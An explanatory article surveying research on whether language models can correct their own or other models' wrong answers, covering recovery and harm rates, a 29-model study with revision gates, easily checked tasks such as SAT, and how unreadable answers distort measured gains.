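# Whether language models can correct wrong answers, their own or another model's, and how evaluator size changes the outcome

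## What a correction experiment measures

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions in writing. Some of its answers are wrong, and wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as right ones. One popular remedy is a second pass, in which a model is given the question and the first answer and told to find and fix any mistakes. This model may be the one that wrote the answer or a different one, smaller or larger. Researchers usually call this self-correction in either case. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the field by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, uses the term for any method that uses a model to refine a model's responses at the time of use, with or without outside help.

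A second pass can also make answers worse, because the model can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Most experiments therefore use questions with known answers, so that researchers can grade both passes and compare them.

### One problem from start to finish

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes several complete exchanges with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. In one problem, Christina has invited 16 friends to a party and is buying gift bags at 2 dollars each. A quarter of the friends will not come, so she needs 0.75 bags per invited guest. The correct answer is 24 dollars, for 12 bags. GPT-3.5 first acted as the generator, the model that writes the first answer. It subtracted the missing quarter twice, going from 16 guests to 12 and then from 12 guests to 9 bags, and answered 18 dollars.

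The researchers then told GPT-3.5 to review its previous answer and find problems with it. This made GPT-3.5 the evaluator, meaning any model that receives an answer to judge, criticise or correct. In its review, it wrongly blamed the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem states. It then multiplied 16 by 0.75 only once and arrived at 24 dollars. When asked for an improved final answer, it repeated 24, which matched the answer key. The mistaken diagnosis did not affect the score, because only the final number counts. This is intrinsic self-correction, because GPT-3.5 received no new outside information between the two answers.

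The same procedure made another correct answer wrong. Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost 5 dollars, so GPT-3.5 correctly answered that 30 days of yogurt cost 75 dollars. In its review, it said it had made a mistake, kept the correct daily cost of 2.50 dollars, but multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and got 37.50 dollars. On a third problem, its original answer of 260 sheep was correct. The review began with an apology for a mistake but reached 260 again.

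An instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model. In one, they told the model that the answer could be correct or incorrect. Accuracy fell with every wording, from 91.5% to between 88% and 91% after one round.

All three problems come from GSM8K, a dataset used throughout this research. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that people wrote for the dataset, including 1,319 in the test set. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. Each answer is a single number, so a program can mark thousands of them.

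Leading models were solving about 95% of GSM8K by early 2025, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), which also found faults in at least 5% of the questions it sampled. One faulty problem mentions ten cow stalls at the start and twenty at the end. When a strong model misses only a few dozen questions, some of its apparent errors may be faults in the test, which a correction experiment can't reliably fix. Models did still make real errors after the test was cleaned up. Familiarity with the test is another problem. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, a newly written set in the same style. Xwin-Math-7B scored 52.9% on the old set and 42.8% on the new one, while Llama-2-70B lost only about two points. The ten-point drop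 suggests that Xwin-Math-7B's training material resembled the old test too closely.

### Verdict, critique, new answer

"Checking an answer" can mean any of three tasks. A verifier gives only a verdict, correct or incorrect. A critic writes comments on what is wrong. A reviser writes a new answer.

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". Its example is a GSM8K problem about razors that come in packs of four at 4 dollars a pack, with a second pack free and a 2-dollar coupon. Google's PaLM-2-L charged for both packs and answered 75 cents a razor. When told to assess that answer, the same model wrote that the second pack was free, so each razor cost 25 cents and the answer was incorrect. This critique included the corrected answer, but other experiments separate critique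 from correction. For example, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instructs the critic to list demonstrable errors or write "No errors found", and forbids it to give a new answer.

The separation matters because a model can do well at one task and badly at another. Yin Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected three models' wrong answers on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and tested each model on its own errors. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, judged only 15 of its 148 wrong answers incorrect. When told to check each step and correct any errors, it fixed 43 of the 148. GPT-3.5 judged 137 of its 168 wrong answers incorrect and fixed 45.

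A model that repairs nearly three times as many errors as it flags is probably solving the problem again, as Yin Li suggests. A fresh attempt can reach the right number without locating the error. GPT-3.5's high detection score also calls for caution, because the test contained only wrong answers and a model that called every answer incorrect would have scored 100%.

### Four outcomes and one equation

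After both passes are graded, every question falls into one of four groups. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the counts for an experiment in which Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again when shown a worked solution by another model, Mistral.

| First answer | Second answer | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | kept | 305 |
| right | wrong | spoiled | 114 |
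| wrong | right | recovered | 32 |
| wrong | wrong | still wrong | 49 |

Two rates summarise the table. The recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that are right after revision, here 32 of 81, or 40%. The harm rate is the share of right first answers that are wrong after revision, here 114 of 419, or 27%. Revision lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral recovered 263 of 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of 173 right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

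The terms "harm rate" and "recovery rate" come from Zhang (2026), who applied them to 29 open models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* Reitich uses the terms "corruption" and "correction". *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already split the outcome in the same way, into the probability that the second answer is right when the first was right and the probability that it is right when the first was wrong.

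The rates determine the change in accuracy exactly. Let a be the first accuracy, as a fraction of all questions. The wrong answers make up 1 − a, and revision turns a share of them, the recovery rate, into right answers. The right answers make up a, and revision loses a share of those, the harm rate. Hence:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

The same reviser can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many answers were right before revision. Suppose a reviser corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones, and it reviews answers to 2,000 questions. If the generator got half of them right, the reviser corrects 400 of the 1,000 wrong answers and spoils 30 of the 1,000 right ones, a net gain of 370 answers, or 18.5 percentage points. If the generator got 95% right, the same reviser corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 57 of the 1,900 right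 ones, which lowers accuracy by 0.85 points.

Setting the change to zero gives a break-even harm rate of recovery rate × (1 − a) / a. Above that rate, revision lowers accuracy.

| First accuracy | Change with 40% recovery and 3% harm | Break-even harm rate at 40% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +18.5 points | 40% |
| 75% | +7.75 points | 13.3% |
| 90% | +1.3 points | 4.4% |
| 95% | −0.85 points | 2.1% |
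| 99% | −2.57 points | 0.4% |

Reitich points out that when 95% of first answers are right, a reviser that corrects every wrong answer would still lower accuracy if it made more than one in 19 of the right answers wrong.

The table holds the two rates fixed while the first accuracy varies, but in real experiments the rates may change too. They depend on the reviser, the instruction and the set of problems. If a generator makes few errors, those errors may also be harder to correct. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate model in Yin Li's test at 94%, repaired only 5 of its 30 errors. Thirty errors are too few to confirm this pattern, but if it holds, the lower recovery rate would lower the break-even point further.

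Accuracy before and after correction doesn't show how many wrong answers a model repaired or how many right ones it spoiled. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Reitich worked out which combinations of repaired and spoiled answers fit those totals. GPT-4 started with 9 wrong answers, so it may have repaired none of them and spoiled 8 right ones, or repaired all 9 and spoiled 17. The recovery rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

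### Rates for verdicts, and the oracle problem

Verdicts need separate rates because a verdict does not change the answer. The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers that a verifier calls correct. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it calls correct; many papers report its complement, the "true negative rate". In Yin Li's test, the false acceptance rate was 90% for Claude 3 Haiku and 18% for GPT-3.5. Overall agreement with the answer key is a poor substitute for these two rates. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a verifier that calls every answer correct agrees with the key 95% of the time but catches no errors.

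In practice, a verifier often decides which answers go to a reviser. The reviser can then spoil a right answer or fix a wrong one only if the verifier rejects it.

Some early studies used the answer key to select only the wrong answers for revision. Researchers call such information an oracle. The reported gains of two well-known methods, RCI Prompting and Reflexion, came from using one. Kamoi and colleagues class the practice as unrealistic because someone who already has the right answers doesn't need a model to find them. In the terms above, an oracle is a verifier with a true acceptance rate of 100% and a false acceptance rate of 0%. Correct answers are never revised, so the harm rate is zero, the second half of the equation disappears, and accuracy cannot fall.

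Huang and colleagues compared revision with and without the answer key. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key and fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision without it. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, it rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 41.8% without it. Random guessing with the key would produce most of the CommonSenseQA gain. Each question has five options, so a reviser that picked at random among the options it had not yet tried, and stopped once its answer matched the key, would correct half of all wrong answers in two rounds and raise accuracy to about 88%.

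An unclear first instruction can also make self-correction look more effective than it is, because it lowers the accuracy of the first attempt. In one earlier experiment, a model was meant to write text containing every word on a list, and self-correction reportedly raised coverage of the list from 44% to 67%. However, the first instruction had not made clear that all the words must appear. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement, the first attempt reached 81.8% and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

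### Size, capability and reasoning

Experiments that pair a small model with a large one usually describe each by its size, meaning its number of parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines parameters in its glossary as the numerical components that a model learns from data during training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Llama-2-70B has about 70 billion of them.

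Capability here means how often a model solves the same problems itself. Within a generation, larger models usually solve more, but the link between size and capability is loose and keeps changing. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from the GPT-3 models, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters, and estimated that scoring 80% on GSM8K would take 10^16 parameters if training continued in the same way. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on synthetic problems, passed 80% with the help of a trained verifier. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that the model size needed to reach one particular benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year, but warns that some developers may tune their models to the benchmarks.

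In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) accepts an earlier estimate that reasoning and similar skills per parameter double about every 3.5 months, but finds no such trend in the recall of obscure facts, which still follows parameter count closely. So a small recent evaluator may match a large older generator on arithmetic but lack the facts to check the generator's history answers. If an experiment reports only the sizes of its models, readers can't tell whether size made the difference.

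Much of the recent progress comes from what a model writes before it answers. A chain of thought is a series of steps leading to a final answer. Its effect was large from early on. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters to write out its working, it solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer straight away. Reasoning models are trained to produce such steps, often at length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example with a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube". The reasoning model compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in its chain of thought, and concludes that coffee beans fit better.

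A reasoning model has therefore already done some checking before its first answer is scored. Such models also have high first accuracy on easy tests, where, as Zhang notes, even a small harm rate can cancel a much larger recovery rate.

### Why correction might work, and why it might not

Checking is often easier than solving. Cobbe and colleagues treated this as generally true, and their results gave it some support. A trained verifier that picked the best of 100 candidate solutions improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. However, the verifier was specially trained to choose among candidates, which is a different task from judging a single answer. One reason checking can be easier is that a language model writes its text in order and cannot go back to erase an early mistake, whereas an evaluator starts with the whole solution.

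The opposite expectation is just as natural. Luo and colleagues write that a model able to notice the flaw would not have produced it, and Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer at once. They add that a request for review gives the model more text to respond to, which may lead to a different answer from the one it would have given to the question alone.

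Kamoi and colleagues conclude from their survey that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only in tasks where checking is exceptionally easy. If the task is to name politicians born in New York, an evaluator can check each name separately. If it is to make 24 from four given numbers, the evaluator only has to work out the proposed calculation. But to establish that 18 dollars is wrong for Christina's gift bags, an evaluator has to work out how many bags she needs, which means solving the original problem.

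Whether a model can correct its own answer depends a lot on where the error came from. It may well not repeat a slip in multiplication. If it misread the question, however, it is likely to misread it again and approve its wrong answer. An evaluator with different training might read the question differently. The argument that a model able to notice an error would not have made it is therefore much weaker when a different model made the error.

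## A study of 29 open models revising their own answers

Early reports on self-correction were encouraging, and in 2023 Huang and colleagues set out to find where the gains came from. They followed the procedure used in those reports and in the gift-bag problem, for up to two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on the whole GSM8K test set and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. To save money, they tested the other models on 200 random questions from each set. They also gave the models 100 HotpotQA questions, which require several facts each, to answer from memory.

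| Model | Test | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
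| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Revision never raised accuracy above that of the first answers. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. Accuracy probably fell so sharply on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options are usually somewhat relevant to the question, so a request to find problems can push a model towards one of them. However, Llama-2's accuracy fell almost as far under an instruction that allowed for the answer being correct.

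Huang and colleagues traced the earlier gains to answer keys and to weak first instructions. When they used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K and from 49% to 59% on HotpotQA. They also objected to comparing methods that use many responses with a single answer. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each problem for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

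### Three benchmarks and 82 settings

In September 2026, Zhang, a researcher at Nokia Bell Labs, published a much broader test of intrinsic self-correction. It covers 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 123 billion parameters. The models answered questions from GSM8K and from two sets of yes/no questions, BoolQ and Corr2Cause. Each pairing of a model with a benchmark is one setting, and there are 82 settings because some pairings are missing.

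*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tests reading with yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. The passage says they reached the finals once and lost, so the answer is no. Three of the paper's authors relabelled 110 questions and agreed with the answer key on 90% of them. Half of the disagreements were debatable cases and the rest were annotators' mistakes, so a model that scores 89% may have few real errors left to correct.

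Corr2Cause tests formal reasoning about cause and effect. Jin, Liu and colleagues used a program to generate its puzzles for *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023). Each puzzle lists which variables correlate, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. If all we know is that A correlates with B, it doesn't follow that A causes B, because B might cause A. But if A and B each correlate with C, A and B are independent of each other, and no other variables exist, then A must be a cause of C.

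Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of the 28 BoolQ settings, 10 of the 28 GSM8K settings and 9 of the 26 Corr2Cause settings. Most of the changes on BoolQ were small. Twelve of the 20 losses were below one percentage point, and the largest gain was 1.7 points. The largest loss was Devstral-2-123B's fall from 91.4% to 30.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so many of its second answers probably contained no readable yes or no, rather than the wrong one. Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong.

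### Same recovery rate, opposite results

Zhang gives the full counts of repaired and spoiled answers for a few settings. Three of these settings show how the accuracy equation works on real data, where *a* is again the first accuracy.

| Setting | First accuracy | Wrong answers recovered | Right answers spoiled | (1 − a) × recovery rate | a × harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
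| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 28.89 | 3.34 | +25.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | 9.86 | 3.34 | +6.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | 3.73 | 4.86 | −1.13 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The 70-billion-parameter model spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers than Llama-3.1-8B did, but only the larger model lost accuracy, because it started with eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. It would have broken even if it had spoiled 4.2% of its right answers, but it spoiled 5.4%. Llama-3.1-8B started with so few right answers that it would have gained accuracy even if it had spoiled all of them. On BoolQ, spoiling few right answers mattered more than repairing many wrong ones. Olmo-3.1-32B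 repaired only 21% of its wrong answers there, but it spoiled just 1.4% of its right ones and gained 1.7 points.

Llama-3.1-70B had a limited ability to tell its wrong answers from its right ones, but revision still lowered its accuracy. The model changed 281 answers, and because each question had only two possible answers, every change either corrected an error or created one. If it had chosen which answers to change at random, about 30 of the changes would have been corrections. Instead, 122 were corrections and 159 created errors.

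Some of Llama-3.1-8B's large gain may come from having a second chance after the test procedure limited its first attempt, much as in the earlier work with weak first instructions. Its first score of 17.4% is below even the 20.6% of Cobbe and colleagues' small GPT-3 model. In the same table, Qwen2.5-72B started at 40.9%, about half the score of a mathematics model a tenth of its size. Scores this low are probably due more to the test procedure than to the models. At least one model had only 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its answer, which can cut a worked solution short.

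Corr2Cause scores can mislead in a different way because most of the correct answers are "no". Jin and colleagues report that a program that always answers "no" scores 84.77%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both score exactly 84.77% in Zhang's table, before and after revision. After revision, only two of the 26 models beat that figure, by half a point at most. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the largest gain in the study, rising from 56.1% to 83.7% on this benchmark. It may have reasoned better the second time or just answered "no" more often, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

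### The wording of the request

The instruction to revise also affects the result. In a separate experiment on BoolQ, Zhang held the first answers of 11 models fixed and tried five kinds of instruction. A neutral one was to check the answer quickly and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pressed the model, mildly or strongly, to keep its answer. The last two pressed it to switch if its earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness.

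All five wordings lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Stronger pressure to switch led models to fix more wrong answers but spoil even more right ones, as one would expect when most first answers are right. The drop under the "keep" instructions is more surprising, because a model that never changed its answer would lose no accuracy. These models must still have changed some answers, more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

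Prompt wording made a bigger difference for the older Llama-2. Huang and colleagues found that its GSM8K score fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round when they asked it to verify its answer and explain, and to 43.5% when they asked it to report any serious problems. After a second round, the score with the better wording fell to 41.5%.

### Deciding when to revise

If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could try to revise only where it helps. Zhang tested this with a gate, a small statistical model that determines from the first answer whether to request a revision. Its inputs include the probability the language model gave its answer, the output's length and whether the answer was in the right format. Zhang trained each gate on questions with known answers, where it was clear whether revision had helped or harmed.

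A gate has two simpler policies to beat, keeping every first answer and revising every answer:

gain over keeping everything = (recoveries allowed − spoiled answers allowed) / number of questions

gain over revising everything = (spoiled answers prevented − recoveries prevented) / number of questions

The gate's best case is Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. The model scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised everything, and 86.0% with the gate. The gate allowed 276 recoveries and 106 spoiled answers, a net gain of 170 answers out of 3,270. It added much less with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where it prevented 20 spoiled answers but also blocked 12 recoveries. That raised the gain from revision, already 25.5 points, by another 0.6.

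Gates also reduced the gains from revision. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 27.6 points when it revised every answer, but with the gate its score stayed at 56.1%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 66.6% to 77.8% on the same benchmark when it revised every answer, but only to 71.3% with the gate. Judging by Zhang's counts, that gate kept 17 correct answers from being changed to wrong ones, but it also kept 163 wrong answers from being corrected.

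The gate beat both simple policies in 29 of the 78 settings with a full gate result, and 19 of those 29 were on BoolQ. The median gain over the first answers was half a point or less on every benchmark. A selection rule determined which of the three policies to use in each setting. In 10 of the 82 settings, the selected policy did worse than keeping the first answers.

The second formula shows that a gate beats revising everything only if it blocks more harmful changes than helpful ones. Gates often fail where revision is already working because most changes there are repairs, which leaves few harmful ones to block. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) derives a related criterion for when a gate based on a model's confidence can beat revising everything.

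Zhang's gates can block a revision before the model writes it, which saves compute. The alternative is to write the revision first and then decide whether to accept it. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tests such a rule on two small Qwen3 models and six benchmarks. The rule accepts a revision only if a score for the answer goes up. After one round, both models did better with this rule than when the revision always replaced the original answer. Further rounds with the rule brought no more gains and sometimes a slight loss.

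### How far to trust the numbers

Zhang acknowledges serious weaknesses in this study. The 82 results come from saved summaries of earlier runs, and Zhang could recompute the accuracies from the original records for only two of them, both on GSM8K. The recomputed accuracies matched the summaries, but the checks also showed how differently the runs worked.

In one of these runs, OLMo-3-7B had exactly 533 right answers before and after revision. The procedure kept the old answer unless the model clearly asked for a change, and 432 answers were kept by default, so the unchanged total doesn't show that the model reconsidered its answers and decided to keep them. The other run, with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, used a different sampling setting, a different prompt format and a limit of 1,024 tokens for reasoning. The model hit that limit on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts, so its revisions often followed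 incomplete reasoning. Comparisons between models in the table are therefore weak evidence about the models.

The records also contradict each other in places. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on GSM8K rises from 35.5% to 36.1% in the main table but falls to about 8% in an older plot. Three gates are recorded as revising every answer, yet their accuracy differs from the accuracy of revising every answer without a gate, which is impossible if both figures describe the same questions.

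The gate results are the least reliable. Some earlier versions of the training program chose the gate's threshold using the validation data they were given, and Zhang can't determine which version produced which result. If a threshold was tuned on the same questions later used to test it, the reported gain is too high. Zhang calls these results exploratory. The counts of repaired and spoiled answers are more reliable, at least for showing that the same procedure can help in one setting and hurt in another.

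### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

On Zhang's benchmarks, a model has little except its own reasoning to check an answer against. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, from June 2026, deliberately includes a task where checking is easy. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the model gets a list of conditions such as "x1 is true or x2 is false" and must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but the model can check one by going through the list.

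All five models improved on the 234 SAT problems. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. The models changed very few right answers to wrong ones. Mistral Large, which at first got about two thirds of the problems wrong, did this on only about 6% of those it had solved. It would probably have gotten many more of these wrong if it had ignored its first answer and started over, so it must have been doing some checking.

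The SAT reviser did have one advantage over the first prompt, an instruction to go through the conditions one by one. The authors tested their prompts to make sure the revision step added no new information about the task. But they didn't compare revision with other uses of the same computing time, such as a vote over several attempts, so the experiment can't show that revision is the best use of a second pass.

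The same pattern appears, though more weakly, in BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two other language models rated 23 of its tasks for how easy the answers are to check and how much reasoning the tasks need. Tasks rated higher on either measure tended to have larger average gains from revision, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Revision raised scores by 16 points on logic puzzles like "who owns the zebra?" and lowered them by 4 points on film recommendations.

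When no answer is clearly right or wrong, a model may revise for the sake of revising. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7% of the time when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often, and their scores rose.

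### Free text and multiple choice

The form of the answer may matter as well as the task. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in two forms, once with options to choose from and once without. One set, DisambiguationQA, asks whom a pronoun refers to. The other, TinyTruthfulQA, contains questions that invite a popular misconception. The models reviewed their earlier responses up to five times. These are the average scores of the six models with the simplest prompt:

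| Test and format | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisambiguationQA, free text | 21.3% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| DisambiguationQA, multiple choice | 36.5% | 35.3% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| TinyTruthfulQA, free text | 73.3% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| TinyTruthfulQA, multiple choice | 57.5% | 59.5% | 61.2% | 61.9% |

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that free-text answers improve quickly, but later revisions stray from the question and replace right answers with wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers change less, so models keep right answers but also tend to leave wrong ones uncorrected. The averages on DisambiguationQA fit this account, but on TinyTruthfulQA, free-text accuracy falls in the first round and never fully recovers. The two sets have only about 120 and 95 questions, respectively, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

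One example shows both tendencies. Asked which church all Mexicans belong to, Llama-3.1-8B first answered the Roman Catholic Church. It withdrew this answer in the next round and by the third had settled on the correct one, "None". When given options to choose from, it picked a wrong one, switched to another wrong one for several rounds, and chose the correct one only in the fifth round.

Multiple-choice answers were stable in this study, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp drop in accuracy for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 on CommonSenseQA, also a multiple-choice test. The prompt wording may explain part of the difference, since Rahmani and colleagues only asked the models to review their responses, without mentioning problems. Their models were also newer. Still, the CommonSenseQA results show that a list of options isn't enough to keep models from changing right answers to wrong ones.

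### Stronger and weaker models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports that its strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained least on most of the reasoning tests, and suggests that the model had little room to improve. The published counts also give each model's recovery and harm rates. The BBEH columns cover the questions without answer options.

| Model | SAT, first accuracy | SAT, recovery rate | SAT, harm rate | BBEH, first accuracy | BBEH, recovery rate | BBEH, harm rate |
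|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 6% | 17% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 1% | 38% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 0% | 29% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 1% | 35% | 22% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 100% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 0.5% |

On BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro had fewer errors to repair than any other model and also repaired the smallest share of them. This fits Yin Li's proposal that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which resist self-correction. On SAT, however, stronger models generally repaired a larger share, although Gemini 3 Pro had only seven errors there. This may be because a SAT problem that is hard to solve is no harder to check than an easy one with the same number of conditions. Gemini 3 Pro also changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones on either test, so revision was safe for it even where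 it improved results little.

Revision also failed to help Mistral Large at Wordle, a word-guessing game in which it scored close to zero. The authors conclude that a model needs some ability at a task before revision can help.

Rahmani and colleagues found that larger models gave better first answers, especially on the harder DisambiguationQA, but that greater size did not lead to steady improvement over the rounds of revision. On free-text TinyTruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B scored 84.2% both before revision and after five rounds, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, from the same family, fell from 81.1% to 68.4%. When given answer options, both models ended slightly higher than they started.

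## Whether a measured correction is a real change of answer

Automatic grading programs usually mark an answer they can't read as wrong, so a measured correction may not be a real change of answer. Suppose a model correctly works out that Christina's gift bags cost 24 dollars but reaches its length limit before writing the final line. The program finds no answer and marks the question wrong. On the second pass, the model writes two sentences of review and ends with 24. Measured accuracy rises, although the model's answer did not change. Accuracy can also fall without a change of answer if the first response is complete but the review reaches the length limit before its final line.

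Mingguang Chen, Bo Qu and Licheng Wang ran into this problem in their early runs for *The Calibration Floor*. Their prompt showed a placeholder where the answer should go, and models sometimes copied it. Their review instruction also led models to redo the whole solution and hit the length limit. They fixed the prompts, kept some of the old results for comparison, and worked out how much of each change in accuracy came only from whether the answers could be read.

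### Splitting the change in accuracy

The method sorts questions by whether the program could read the first answer, the second, both or neither. The change in accuracy then splits exactly:

total change = content change + format recovered − format lost

The content change covers only questions with two readable answers. It is the number of corrected answers minus the number of spoiled ones. "Format recovered" counts right second answers that follow an unreadable first one, and "format lost" counts right first answers that precede an unreadable second one. Each count is a share of all the questions in the test. Here is an invented set of 100 questions:

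| First answer | Second answer | Questions | Right at first | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readable | readable | 78 | 64 | 63 |
| unreadable | readable | 17 | 0 | 12 |
| readable | unreadable | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| unreadable | unreadable | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 66 | 75 |

If revision corrected 3 answers and spoiled 4 among the 78 questions in the first row, the content change would be −1 point. With 12 points of format recovered and 2 lost, the total would be +9. By an ordinary count, the model would have corrected 15 of its 34 wrong answers, or 44%. Among the readable answers, it would have corrected 3 of 14 wrong ones, or 21%, and spoiled 4 correct ones.

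### What the split shows

Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and Gemma-4-12B. Their 29 settings included grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), school science questions (ARC), trivia and programming. The models had up to two rounds of review. The standard instruction was to check the reasoning briefly, state in one or two sentences whether it held up, and give a final answer. The researchers excluded any setting in which a quarter or more of the first or revised answers were unreadable.

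The largest gain was Qwen3.5-9B's 14.5 points on MMLU, of which only 0.7 points came from changes in content. The 4B model's 10.5-point gain on the same test came entirely from format. In the 12 settings where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format effect was larger than the content effect by a median of 5.5 points. Choosing settings with many unreadable answers makes large format effects likely, but it doesn't force the content effect to be small.

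A format problem can reverse a result. Revision lowered Qwen3.5-4B's GSM8K score by 6.8 points with the old prompts but raised it by 1.0 with the repaired ones, and the content change was −0.3 points both times. Chen and colleagues say that the format effect follows the total change far more closely than the content effect does in all eight settings they compared this way, but their figures don't support this. Qwen3.5-2B lost 21.3 points on GSM8K with the old prompts, and 9 of those points came from content changes.

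### Forcing a readable answer

The researchers acknowledge that the split has a weakness. Whether a question ends up in the readable group depends partly on the revision itself. Hard questions tend to need long solutions, which are more likely to be cut off, so the readable group probably contains fewer errors to correct. When an unreadable answer becomes a right one, the model may really have solved the problem between the two answers. Counting every such case as a real correction would raise the content change for Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU from 0.7 points to 14.5.

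To narrow this range, Chen and colleagues left the text of both answers unchanged and added a prompt for the final answer. The model could then produce only a valid option letter or, on GSM8K, a number. This made every answer readable in the 14 settings they tried. If the original gain was due only to format, it should shrink to the content change.

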